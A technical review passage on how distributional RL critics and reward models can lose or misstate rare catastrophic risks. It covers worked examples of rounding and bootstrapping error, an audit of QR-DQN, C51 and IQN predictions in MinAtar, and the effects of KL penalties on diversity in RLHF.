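The Wasserstein distance can shrink without the critic recovering any of the lost probability. Fifty steps before B, the gap between the two discounted outcomes is 110 × 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.57, so the Wasserstein-1 error is 0.0057, but the missing probability is still 0.01. That may not matter if only discounted returns matter, but it does for a safety limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

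### How errors add up

Exact updates eventually remove any error in the initial guess if episodes have a fixed length. The last state's target comes from real rewards, and each update carries the correct distribution one step further back. In practice every fit adds a new error. If each fit adds at most ε and the update has a contraction factor c, the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+c+c^2+\dots)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-c}$$

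With γ = 0.99, the accumulated error is at most 100ε in a Wasserstein distance and about 200ε in the square root of the Cramér distance. In total variation, the bound is ε times the number of fits, so it grows without limit. Over 20 steps, an error of 0.0005 per fit could add up to 0.01, enough to remove all of the catastrophe's probability in the running example.

### Three forks and 128 particles

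The rounding in a particle critic is an error of this kind. Suppose an agent passes up to three forks. At each fork, it has a 10% chance of continuing towards a catastrophe; otherwise, the episode ends with a return of +10. Continuing past the third fork gives a return of -100. There is no discounting, and the critic fits its 128 equally weighted particles perfectly to each target.

| | True probability of -100 | Particles needed for the target | Stored probability | True CVaR at 0.01 | Critic's CVaR at 0.01 |
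|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third fork | 0.1 | 12.8 | 13/128 | -100 | -100 |
| Second fork | 0.01 | 1.3 | 1/128 | -100 | -76 |
| First fork | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 | -1 | 10 |

At the first fork, the rare outcome's probability in the target is a tenth of what one particle represents, so the fit gives it no particle. The updates for every earlier state then compute their targets from a prediction that omits the rare outcome.

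A critic with 128 particles would also give the catastrophe zero probability at the first fork if it learned from complete episodes, because 0.001 is below half its resolution floor. But bootstrapping can lose even risks well above the floor. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with a 0.001 chance of a return of -100, and gets +10 if it survives them all. The total risk at the start is 9.5%, so a critic trained on complete returns would put 12 of its 128 particles at -100. A critic trained one step at a time rounds 0.001 down to zero at the last step. At the step before, it combines that zero with another 0.001 and rounds down again. The same thing happens at every earlier step, so it predicts no risk at any of the 100 steps.

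Rounding can also exaggerate a risk. With a 0.0045 chance per step, the early updates round up, so ten steps before the end the critic predicts a risk of 7.8% when the true risk is 4.4%. Further back, its prediction stops rising at 13%, although the true risk is 59% 200 steps before the end.

Longer targets reduce the error because the critic rounds less often. If each target in the first example includes ten real steps before it uses a prediction, the risk per update is about 0.01, or 1.3 particles. The critic then predicts 7.8% at the start, fairly close to the true 9.5%. The random rounding that Haußmann and Kandemir use also helps, since it keeps the stored probability correct on average. A fixed grid has no minimum probability it can store, so if it includes -100 and +10, it can store exactly 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 at the three forks. With discounting, the outcomes would fall between grid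 points and spread out.

### Fitted likelihood estimation

Critics trained with forward KL can have error guarantees even though Bellman updates don't contract KL. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (Wu, Uehara and Sun, 2023) proposed fitted likelihood estimation (FLE), which learns a policy's return distribution from data that another policy may have collected.

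For episodes of H steps, the algorithm divides the data into H parts and works backwards from the last step. For each recorded transition, it samples the next action from the policy being evaluated, draws a return from the distribution already learned for the next step, and adds the recorded reward. It then fits a model to these sums by maximum likelihood and moves one step back. Any model that can generate samples and compute likelihoods works, such as a Gaussian mixture.

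Wu and colleagues measure the error in total variation. The Bellman update can't increase this distance, and the algorithm makes only H fits, so the errors simply add:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{predicted},\text{true})\le\sqrt{C}\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}\zeta_h$$

Here ζ_h is the root-mean-square error of the fit at step h over the data. The coverage constant C limits how many times larger the mean squared error can be in the situations the policy encounters than in the data. If the policy reaches some dangerous state ten times as often as that state appears in the data, C could be 10.

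To show that the fits will be accurate, the proof also assumes Bellman completeness, which means that the set of models available at each step contains the exact Bellman update of every model available at the next step. The 128-particle critic violates this assumption because it can't represent a tenth of a particle. The three-fork chain satisfies it if the models are mixtures of the known final rewards with adjustable weights (each reward needs a little spread so that it has a density). FLE could then learn weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

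If the total variation error is below 0.01, the critic must still give the catastrophe in the running example some probability. To guarantee an error that small with 95% confidence, the bound requires about four billion transitions, assuming 20 steps, 1,000 candidate models per step and perfect coverage. For a catastrophe with probability 0.001, it requires a hundred times as many.

The bound on CVaR is looser still. Wu and colleagues show that the error in CVaR at level α is at most 2/α times the range of returns times the total variation error. In the running example, losing the catastrophe changes CVaR at level 0.01 by 110, while the bound is 220. Guaranteeing that CVaR to within 5 would require a total variation error of about 0.0002.

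For discounted tasks without a fixed end, the number of updates has no limit and the guarantee in total variation no longer works. Wu and colleagues switch to Wasserstein distances there. The usual contraction result concerns the worst state, but training controls only an average error, so they proved a new one. If the average weights states by how often the policy visits them, with later visits discounted, the contraction factor for Wasserstein-k is

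$$\gamma^{\,1-1/(2k)}$$

or √γ for Wasserstein-1. Moving from the current states to the next ones can raise the weight of any state by a factor of at most 1/γ, which uses up part of the gain from discounting. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses the same result for a quantile method. An average of this kind gives little weight to states like the third fork, which the agent reaches in only 1% of episodes.

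Wu and colleagues tested FLE on a 20-step "combination lock", in which one wrong action moves the agent permanently from a good chain to a bad one. The final reward is close to 1 on the good chain and close to -1 on the bad one. The table gives the total variation error, which they estimated from histograms. Predictions for step 1 have gone through the most updates.

| | Step 19 | Step 10 | Step 1 |
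|---|---|---|---|
| FLE with a Gaussian mixture | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| FLE with a diffusion model | 0.109 | 0.234 | 0.292 |
| Grid of 100 returns | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| 100 quantiles | 0.167 | 0.494 | 0.603 |

The grid's error stayed about the same over 18 updates, while the quantile critic's more than tripled. The comparison is somewhat biased against the quantile critic, because total variation counts a slightly misplaced point as completely wrong. The comparison also doesn't test one-in-a-hundred outcomes, since at step 1 each ending had a probability of at least 6%. The diffusion model's error nearly tripled too, so maximum likelihood training doesn't by itself prevent errors from building up.

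### Estimating rare events from short transitions

Bootstrapping can also make rare events much easier to estimate. To estimate the 0.001 risk at the first fork with a relative standard error of 10%, an evaluator who counts complete episodes needs about 100,000. The evaluator can instead estimate the 10% chance at each fork separately and multiply the three results. If episodes can start at any fork, this takes 2,700 transitions from each, or 8,100 in total. With six forks, the two methods need about 100 million episodes and 32,400 transitions, respectively.

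Cheng and Weare (2024) proved a general version of this result in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the standard name for bootstrapping. They analysed least-squares TD, which estimates every transition probability from its observed frequency and then solves the Bellman equation for all states at once. Under three assumptions, the number of transitions needed for a given relative accuracy grows at most with the cube of the number of states, even where counting complete episodes would need exponentially many.

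One assumption is that the data include enough transitions from every state. In the three-fork example, if every episode starts at the first fork, multiplying the three observed frequencies gives exactly the fraction of episodes that ended in catastrophe, so TD has no advantage. Cheng and Weare compared two ways of choosing starting states on a line of states where the agent rarely crosses from one region to another. When they spread the starting states evenly, the error grew more slowly than the cube of the number of states. When they drew starting states in proportion to how often the process visits them, the error grew exponentially, and with 80 states and more than five million transitions, the method usually failed to produce an estimate.

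The other two assumptions are that reasonably likely transitions connect all the states and that long jumps are very improbable. The three forks meet these assumptions, but the running example doesn't, because its catastrophe happens in a single transition with probability 0.01. There are no intermediate steps to estimate separately, so the evaluator has to observe the rare transition itself.

Cheng and Weare's result about expectations also applies to probabilities, because the probability of a catastrophe is the expected value of a reward that is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. Their method stores this expectation as an ordinary number, so an estimate of 0.001 can be accurate to within a few percent, whereas a 128-particle critic would round a probability that small to zero. A designer who mainly needs the probability of one known catastrophe could avoid this rounding by training a separate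 critic to estimate it.

That critic would still need suitable data and a suitable algorithm. The proof covers a finite set of states and a method that processes all its data together. Cheng and Weare note that ordinary online TD, which makes a small correction after each transition, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. Deep reinforcement learning makes the same kind of small corrections, but to a neural network instead of a table.

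*Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning the return distribution with a grid critic whose outputs are linear functions of given features takes about as many samples as learning the mean return with an ordinary critic. But the paper measures error in Wasserstein-1 distance, to which a rare outcome contributes little. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns range from 0 to 10, so dropping an outcome of probability 0.01 adds at most 0.1 to the error.

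### When the policy changes

These guarantees apply to a fixed policy. An agent that is still learning changes its policy as its predictions change, usually by choosing the action with the highest predicted mean. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the mean still converges in this case, at the usual rate. The return distribution may not converge, because two actions can have almost the same mean and very different risks.

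Suppose the agent must choose between the gamble in the running example, with a mean of 8.9, and a certain return of 8.8. If the critic underestimates both outcomes of the gamble by 0.2, its Wasserstein-1 error is only 0.2, but the agent now prefers the safe action. After one update, the critic predicts a certain 8.8 at the preceding state, although the best policy would give +10 or -100. With no discounting, the error there is 2.28, more than ten times as large, and the prediction no longer includes the -100 outcome. Bellemare and colleagues used a similar example to prove that the update with a greedy policy is not a contraction.

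They also showed that the predictions may never settle. If the safe action returns exactly 8.9, both actions are optimal, and a badly chosen tie-breaking rule can alternate between them. At the preceding state, the predicted mean stays at 8.9, while CVaR at level 0.01 switches between -100 and 8.9 with every update. Exact ties are unusual, but noise in training can have the same effect when two means are close. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that small gradient steps soften this instability by averaging over the changing policies. In this example, an even average would give the catastrophe a probability of 0.005, which is wrong for both actions.

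A smoother policy is another remedy. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the agent gets a bonus for choosing its actions randomly, so a small change in the predicted means changes its choices gradually. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves convergence results for the return distributions of such agents. How gradually the choices change depends on the strength of the bonus, called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the error of 0.2 reduces the probability of taking the gamble from 52.5% to 47.5%, and the predicted probability of catastrophe at the state before falls only from 0.0053 to 0.0047. However, this agent takes the gamble about half the time whether or not it is the better choice. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability of taking the gamble falls from 99.995% to 0.005%, almost as abruptly as under a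 greedy policy.

The policy also determines which rare outcomes the agent experiences. Suppose the safe action returns 9.5 and the agent has correctly learned to avoid the gamble. In the main Atari results, the C51 agent took a random action 1% of the time during training. With two actions, an agent exploring at that rate would try the gamble on 0.5% of its visits to the state and see the catastrophe about once in 20,000 visits. Most of its other tries would return +10. If the critic's estimate of the gamble's average return rises above 9.5, the agent starts to choose the gamble again, and on average takes it about 100 times before the next -100.

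## Whether trained agents' predicted risks are real

To find out whether a trained critic's predicted risks are real, an evaluator has to compare them with the returns the agent actually gets. The choice of error measure matters, because a critic can match the return distribution closely overall and still be badly wrong about the worst outcomes.

### How far off CVaR can be when the overall fit is good

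Since CVaR at level α averages the quantiles below α, and the Wasserstein-1 distance averages the quantile gaps Δ(u) over all levels, the distance limits the error in a critic's CVaR:

$$\bigl|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Q)\bigr|\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}|\Delta(u)|\,du\le\frac{W_1(P,Q)}{\alpha}$$

The first step removes any cancelling between positive and negative gaps. The second extends the integral from the worst fraction α to all levels, which cannot make it smaller.

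At level 0.01, the bound on the CVaR error is 100 times the Wasserstein-1 distance. In the running example, a critic that leaves out the -100 return has a distance of 1.1, which is 1% of the range of returns, but its CVaR is off by 110, exactly the bound. A critic that predicts every return 1.1 too high has the same distance, but its CVaR is off by only 1.1. To guarantee that CVaR at this level is accurate to within 5, the distance must be at most 0.05.

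### Why average scores hardly change

An evaluator usually has a set of observed returns, not the true distribution. A scoring rule gives a number to each pair of a predicted distribution and an observed return, and the evaluator averages these numbers. The rule is proper if no prediction has a lower expected score than the true distribution. Cross-entropy is proper, and so is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for a prediction with cumulative distribution F and an observed return y is

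$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\,\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}_{y\le x}\bigr)^2dx$$

with the weight w(x) equal to 1 everywhere. The expected CRPS of a wrong prediction exceeds that of the truth by the Cramér distance between them, which is only 0.011 for the critic that omits the catastrophe from the running example.

When the return is +10, that critic scores better than the true distribution (0 against 0.011, where lower is better). It scores worse only when the return is -100 (110 against 107.8). In 37% of test sets of 100 returns, no return is -100, so that critic scores better than the true distribution on the whole set.

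Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved more generally that under every proper scoring rule, a prediction can have a much heavier tail than the truth and still come arbitrarily close to the best expected score. Their proof mixes a tiny share of a far worse distribution into the true one. As that share shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible, but the worst predicted outcomes stay as bad as before. Suppose a critic predicts the running example correctly, except for an extra one-in-a-million chance of a return of -1,000,000. Its expected CRPS rises by about 0.000001, while its CVaR at level 0.01 falls from -100 to -200.

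The theorem concerns features of the extreme tail, such as the worst possible return. Quantiles are easier to evaluate because each has a score whose expected value is lowest at the correct answer. CVaR has no such score on its own, but Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that CVaR and the quantile at the same level have one jointly. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that even a valid score can vary too much between samples to be useful. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

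### Checking the tail separately

A threshold-weighted CRPS sets w(x) to 1 below a chosen return and 0 above it. Suppose one critic predicts the catastrophe perfectly but predicts 9 instead of 10 for the ordinary outcome, while another predicts the ordinary outcome correctly but omits the catastrophe. The ordinary CRPS penalizes the first critic by 0.98 and the second by only 0.011. With a threshold at -50, the penalties are 0 and 0.005, so the critic that kept the catastrophe ranks first. The weighting doesn't reduce the number of test returns needed. The critic that omits the catastrophe still scores better than the true distribution in 37% of test sets of 100 returns.

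Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem also covers weighted scores. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together doesn't avoid the problem either. They propose two direct checks, which correspond closely to our tests of probability and severity. The first compares how often outcomes pass a threshold with the predicted probability. The second uses only the outcomes that pass the threshold, and compares how far they exceed it with how far the forecast predicted they would. Both are necessary because a forecast can give every extreme outcome a tenth of its true probability and still describe their relative severity perfectly.

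Allen and colleagues applied their method to rainfall forecasts, but their first check is easy to use on a critic. Suppose that over 10,000 independent visits to various states, a critic gives returns below -50 an average probability of 0.001. If the critic is right, about 10 such returns should occur. Seeing 100 would show that it is wrong.

A critic can predict the right total number of catastrophes and still be wrong about individual states. If half of the states have a true risk of 0.02 and the rest have none, a critic that swaps the two groups still gets the total right. An evaluator can detect this by grouping states by their predicted risk and counting the catastrophes in each group, or by restarting a simulator many times from the same state.

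### An audit of predicted trade-offs

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, used restarts to audit three kinds of critic: QR-DQN with 51 quantiles, C51 and IQN. He trained them on three MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games, with five runs per game for QR-DQN and three per game for each of the others, or 33 in total. The games are random partly because they repeat the agent's previous action 10% of the time.

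The audit checks for states where the critic predicts a trade-off between the two actions with the highest predicted means. It measures the excess gap, which is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two return distributions minus the difference between their means. The excess gap is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. In that case, a cautious agent and a mean-maximizing agent have no reason to choose differently. When the running example is compared with a guaranteed return of 5, the distance is 6 and the means differ by 3.9, so the excess gap is 2.1.

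For each run, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by predicted excess gap and picked 49 from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. For each of the two actions, he restarted the game 2,000 times, forced that action and let the agent play on. He counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if it was larger than the simulated returns could plausibly support, and as confirmed if the simulated excess gap was larger than sampling noise would produce. He corrected both tests for the large number of comparisons.

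The table shows the share of predicted trade-offs refuted in the top 2% of states, with the share for all other states in brackets.

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix | Confirmed, all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% (20%) | 84% (15%) | 66% (5%) | 0 of 735 |
| C51 | 81% (10%) | 95% (16%) | 57% (5%) | 0 of 441 |
| IQN | 64% (7%) | 79% (7%) | 40% (8%) | 0 of 441 |

Small predictions are hard to refute, so some of the difference in refutation rates between the top 2% and the rest comes from the test itself. To measure this, Prasad shuffled QR-DQN's predictions among the audited states of each run. In the top 2%, the test refuted 81% of the shuffled predictions and 79% of the real ones. The critics therefore did no better than chance at assigning their largest predicted trade-offs to states.

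Some of these predictions were clearly wrong. In a fifth of the top Breakout states, the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 simulated futures had the same return, but QR-DQN predicted different risks for the two actions.

To check that the audit could detect real risk, Prasad built a corridor where the agent chooses at each step between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a fair coin toss with the same mean. The gamble's size varies, and the agent can see it. The audit confirmed 97% of the 147 states tested and missed only states where the gamble had no spread. With much smaller gambles, it confirmed 96 to 100% of the real trade-offs at every size. The correlation between predicted and simulated excess gaps was 0.92 with the larger gambles and 0.89 with the smaller ones.

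In the MinAtar games, the correlation was close to zero. Prasad takes this as evidence that the critics' predictions contain no usable information about the true risk, but that conclusion seems too strong. The audit found no real trade-offs in these games, so the simulated excess gaps varied mostly because of sampling noise, and even a very good critic's predictions would have shown little correlation with them. The results do show that the critics often predict trade-offs where none is detectable.

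### Two ways to get the audit wrong

Prasad's first two attempts at the audit gave convincing but wrong results. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so all the restarts from a state replayed the same future and every predicted risk looked false. He noticed only because a game with random events had become deterministic, and he fixed it by giving each copy a new random seed.

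The second attempt failed because the excess gap is never negative, so sampling noise can only raise it. Even two samples from the same distribution have a positive gap, and quadrupling the sample size only halves it. With 200 restarts in one highly variable Breakout state, this false gap averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in 5% of trials. Prasad had counted any gap above a small fixed threshold as real, and so accepted two thirds of the predictions because of noise alone. The final audit instead compares each gap with the gap between two halves of the returns from a single action.

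### Acting on the predicted CVaR

Prasad also tested whether the critics' CVaR predictions led to safer choices. He used states from the top 2% where the two actions' true CVaRs at level 0.1 clearly differed. The table shows the share of states where each rule picked the action with the better true CVaR, with the average CVaR lost by wrong choices in brackets.

| Critic and game | States | Highest predicted CVaR | Highest predicted mean |
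|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% (0.20) | 44% (1.36) |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% (0.65) | 63% (0.30) |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% (0.20) | 48% (0.26) |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% (0.45) | 71% (0.10) |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% (0.67) | 56% (0.20) |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% (0.48) | 57% (0.24) |

QR-DQN's predicted CVaR was useful in Breakout but worse than chance in Seaquest. IQN's predicted CVaR also helped in Breakout, where it picked the safer action 79% of the time, compared with 42% for the predicted mean. In Asterix, it picked the safer action only 47% of the time, compared with 73% for the mean. Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether a critic's risk predictions would help.

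The samples are small, and the Seaquest result for QR-DQN is only weakly significant at level 0.1 (p = 0.045) but much clearer at level 0.25 (p = 0.0008). The states with a clear difference in CVaR had no detectable trade-off, so the safer action was probably also better on average in most of them. If so, the mistakes in the last column come largely from errors in the predicted means.

### Repairs that didn't work

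Better play didn't make the predicted risks more accurate. Across the 33 runs, an agent's score had almost no correlation with its refutation rate. In Breakout, the score nearly doubled between 500,000 and three million training steps, while the refutation rate went from 81% to 83%. Separate runs on the same game also predicted risks in different states. Where one run predicted a large trade-off, the median prediction from the other runs was 3.8% as large. Prasad concludes that the false risks come from training noise and bootstrapping with a changing policy, not from randomness in the game.

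He tried three repairs:

- He trained QR-DQN to choose actions by CVaR at level 0.25. The refutation rate in the top 2% was 88 to 98%, again with no confirmations.
- He averaged the quantiles of five critics. The rate fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout and none in the other games.
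- He rescaled the predicted excess gaps to match simulated ones as well as possible, then tested the rescaling on other states. This worked in the corridor. In the games, it passed the audit only by shrinking the largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size, after which the critics no longer predicted any meaningful trade-off.

Prasad trained a network of the same design directly on the true distributions, and it could fit them, so the format wasn't the obstacle in these games.

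He also audited QR-DQN agents that other developers had trained on the full Atari games. All 14 top predictions failed in Breakout, but only 2 of 14 failed in Seaquest, where the predicted trade-offs were tiny. Those agents had trained without random action repeats and encountered them only in the audit, so the results are not an independent replication.

### False risks and missing risks

The audit is a preprint by a single author, and its games contain few rare catastrophes. The gambles in the corridor are coin tosses, so the positive control doesn't show that a critic can learn a one-in-a-hundred loss. The audit's 2,000 restarts can also miss rare outcomes. An outcome with probability 0.001 would be missing from 14% of samples that size, and one with probability 0.0001 would be missing from 82%. The audit could therefore count a correct prediction as refuted because the predicted risk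 never occurred in the restarts.

Comparing two actions also hides any error they share. If both actions have the return distribution from the running example and the critic omits the catastrophic -100 from both, the predicted and true excess gaps are both zero, so the critic passes the audit.

A critic can predict false risks and miss real ones at the same time. Suppose an action returns -100 with probability 0.005 and +10 otherwise, while the alternative always returns 9. A critic with 51 quantiles has no point for an outcome as rare as the -100. If training noise also spreads its points evenly between 8 and 12, the critic gives a quarter of the probability to returns between 8 and 9, which never occur. Its CVaR at level 0.1 is 8.2, while the true value is 4.5.

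The audit would probably count this critic's predicted trade-off as confirmed, because the -100 would occur about ten times in 2,000 restarts, enough to show that the two actions involve a trade-off. But the critic may have predicted the trade-off for the wrong reason. To find missing catastrophes, an evaluator would also need to compare the predicted and simulated probabilities of returns below a threshold such as -50, including in states where the critic predicts no risk.

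### What risk-averse agents gained in the worst cases

Haußmann and Kandemir compared critics' predictions with simulated returns on robot tasks. Other recent papers on risk-averse agents mostly report the CVaR the agent achieved, without checking whether its critic had predicted it. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) come closest to an indirect check in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They used quantile critics to estimate the CVaR of a safety cost and trained agents to keep it under a fixed limit. If the critics were accurate and training succeeded, the measured CVaR should be under the limit.

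The paper that introduced ORAC compared it with worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which ORAC extends by exploring actions whose costs are uncertain. The risk-neutral agent limits only the average cost. In PointGoal1 and PointButton1, a simulated robot has to avoid obstacles, and in CityLearn the agent manages a building's energy through random power cuts.

| Task and CVaR level | Limit | Risk-neutral | WCSAC | ORAC |
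|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 0.5 | 10 | 25.4 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, 0.25 | 10 | 31.0 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 0.5 | 10 | 29.4 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 0.25 | 10 | 36.1 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, 0.05 | 720 | 861 | 700 | 703 |

The risk-averse agents had much lower costs in bad episodes, but the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage because the risk-neutral agent exceeded its own limit on the average cost in all three tasks. Risk aversion reduced ORAC's reward by at most 7% in PointGoal1, but it more than doubled the penalty for drawing power from the grid in CityLearn. Three of the ten risk-averse results in the table were clearly over the limit, and a fourth was slightly over. Either the critic or the policy update could be responsible, and the experiments don't separate the two.

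Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures for Online and Offline*, trained agents on a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR of the whole episode's return. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100. In a running task with random penalties for speeding, training the same algorithm on this average instead of the mean alone raised CVaR at level 0.2 from 76 to 93 and the mean from 82 to 98. When they trained from a fixed dataset, CVaR at level 0.1 rose from 37 to 44 in a simulation of HIV treatment, but CVaR at level 0.2 fell from 57 to 43 in a hopping task. They suggest that the critic's lowest quantiles were too noisy because few samples determine them.

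Luo and Delage tested their method on a lunar lander that receives a large random reward with a mean of zero if it lands on the right side. Their agent learned to land on the left almost every time and had the best CVaR of the methods compared. It avoided the risk, but an agent can do that with only a rough idea of which side is riskier.

The hazards in these experiments were also fairly common. Where the papers by McCarthy and colleagues and by Moghimi and Ku state the probability of a sudden hazard, it is at least 10%, compared with 1% in the running example. Even with hazards this common, risk-averse training could fail. McCarthy and colleagues used a version of the guarded maze in which the long route has a fixed cost of 4, below the limit of 5. When a guard was present on the short route in 15% of episodes, WCSAC learned to take the long route in 60% of training runs, and ORAC in all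 of them. When the guard was present in 10% of episodes, the figures fell to 30% and 80%. McCarthy and colleagues think the WCSAC agents got stuck because their critics overestimated the cost of the long route. That would be a false risk, but McCarthy and colleagues didn't compare the predicted costs with simulated ones.

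## Language models that predict rewards or estimate rare harms

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare sample responses, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The language model, called the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty usually keeps the policy close to a reference model, typically a copy of the language model from before this stage.

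RLHF with a distributional reward model involves two distributions that are easy to confuse. The policy gives a probability to each possible response, and the KL penalty affects these probabilities. The reward model gives a probability to each possible score of one response, and is fitted to ratings. If the policy stops writing some kind of answer, the reward model's predictions for that answer stay the same, so lost diversity in the policy is not evidence that the reward model has lost a rare, severe outcome. Lost diversity can cause such a loss later if developers retrain the reward model only on the current policy's responses.

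### Reward models that output a distribution

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF (2024)* describes the traditional reward model, which outputs a single number r(x,y) for response y to prompt x. It learns from pairs of responses through the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

$$\Pr(y^+\succ y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

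Training maximises the likelihood of the raters' choices, so it minimises forward KL. But this forward KL compares distributions over which of two responses wins, so it doesn't measure how bad the losing response was.

Suppose 99% of raters would score a response +10, while 1% notice a serious harm and would score it -100. All raters would score an alternative response +5. Then 99% prefer the harmful response, and the Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly by scoring it log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 higher than the alternative. If the minority's score were -1,090, the harmful response's average score would fall to -1, but the gap would still be 4.6, because the fit depends on how many raters prefer each response and not on how severe they think the harm is.

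Distributional preference learning predicts a distribution of scores from such comparisons, so it has the same difficulty. Suppose the model predicts a Gaussian with the correct mean of 8.9 for the harmful response and correctly scores the alternative at 5. A 99% preference for the harmful response then implies a standard deviation of 1.7 and a CVaR of 4.4 at level 0.01, while the true values are 10.9 and -100. Comparisons with much worse responses would help, because the minority would prefer even a response worth -50 to the harmful one.

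Numerical ratings record severity directly. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* proposes fitting quantiles to ratings and using the resulting distribution for risk-aware training. As in QR-DQN, the choice of quantile levels determines which minorities of raters the model can represent. If the levels run from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%, low scores from fewer than 5% of raters do not affect any output.

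A classifier over rating bins minimises forward KL to the raters' distribution, so at its optimum it assigns a probability of 0.01 to the rating given by the 1% minority. But the lowest bin limits how severe a harm the ratings can represent, as the end of the grid limits returns in C51. On a five-point scale, a rater who sees a catastrophe and one who dislikes the answer may both give a 1. If developers use only the mean rating, the response in the example gets 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96.

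Combining ratings may hide the minority's view before training starts. If a dataset stores the average of three independent raters' scores, the average is +10 for 97% of trios and about -27 for almost all the rest. A model that fits these averages perfectly gives the bad outcome nearly three times its true probability but only about a quarter of its true severity. Under majority voting, the minority's view would prevail in only 0.03% of trios. Storing every rating separately avoids both distortions. Developers who know which raters are likely to recognise a harm can also ask them more often and give each of their ratings less weight to compensate.

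### What decides which answers a policy keeps

The usual KL penalty on a policy is a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of variety in trained language models depends more on the rewards, the reference model and the strength of the penalty than on the direction of the KL.

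The usual objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, R(y) the reward for answer y, and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy π* gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). For any two answers,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

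If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is. A reward difference of 0.1 between two answers with equal reference probabilities makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other when β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting.

With a forward KL penalty, the best policy gives answer y probability βπ_ref(y)/(Λ - R(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose answer A has probability 0.9 under the reference model and a reward of 1, while answer B has probability 0.1 and a reward of 1.05. The table shows the best policy's probability for B.

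| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 82% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | 98% |

Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 changes which answer dominates, while the direction of the penalty has a much smaller effect. The direction matters more for the probability of the less likely answer. At β = 0.001, A has a probability of 1.8% under the forward penalty and about 2 × 10⁻²¹ under the reverse penalty.

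GX-Chen and colleagues tested the argument by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either digit earned a reward of 1. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up outputting only one digit, usually 1, which it already output more often before training.

Their remedy changes the reward of every answer above a quality threshold to

$$R(z)+\beta\bigl(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr)$$

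where z is the good answer that the reference model finds most probable. The extra term cancels the differences between reference probabilities, so the best policy makes all good answers equally probable. With this change, many runs gave the two digits about equally often. On a creative chat task, the remedy with a forward KL penalty produced 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with about 3.9 for two standard methods and 4.0 for the untrained model. A separate measure of diversity in meaning was lower for every trained model than for the untrained one.

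The digit experiment only partly fits the theory. When 1s and 2s get the same reward, the best policy keeps the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that model almost never wrote a 2, a run that ends with only 1s has not reached the best policy, so the objective alone can't explain the collapse.

Kruszewski and colleagues, who blame reverse KL itself, aim for the original model's distribution with all incorrect answers removed. For right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy in GX-Chen and colleagues' formula approaches this same distribution as β goes to zero. However, GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be equally probable, while Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the original model's proportions.

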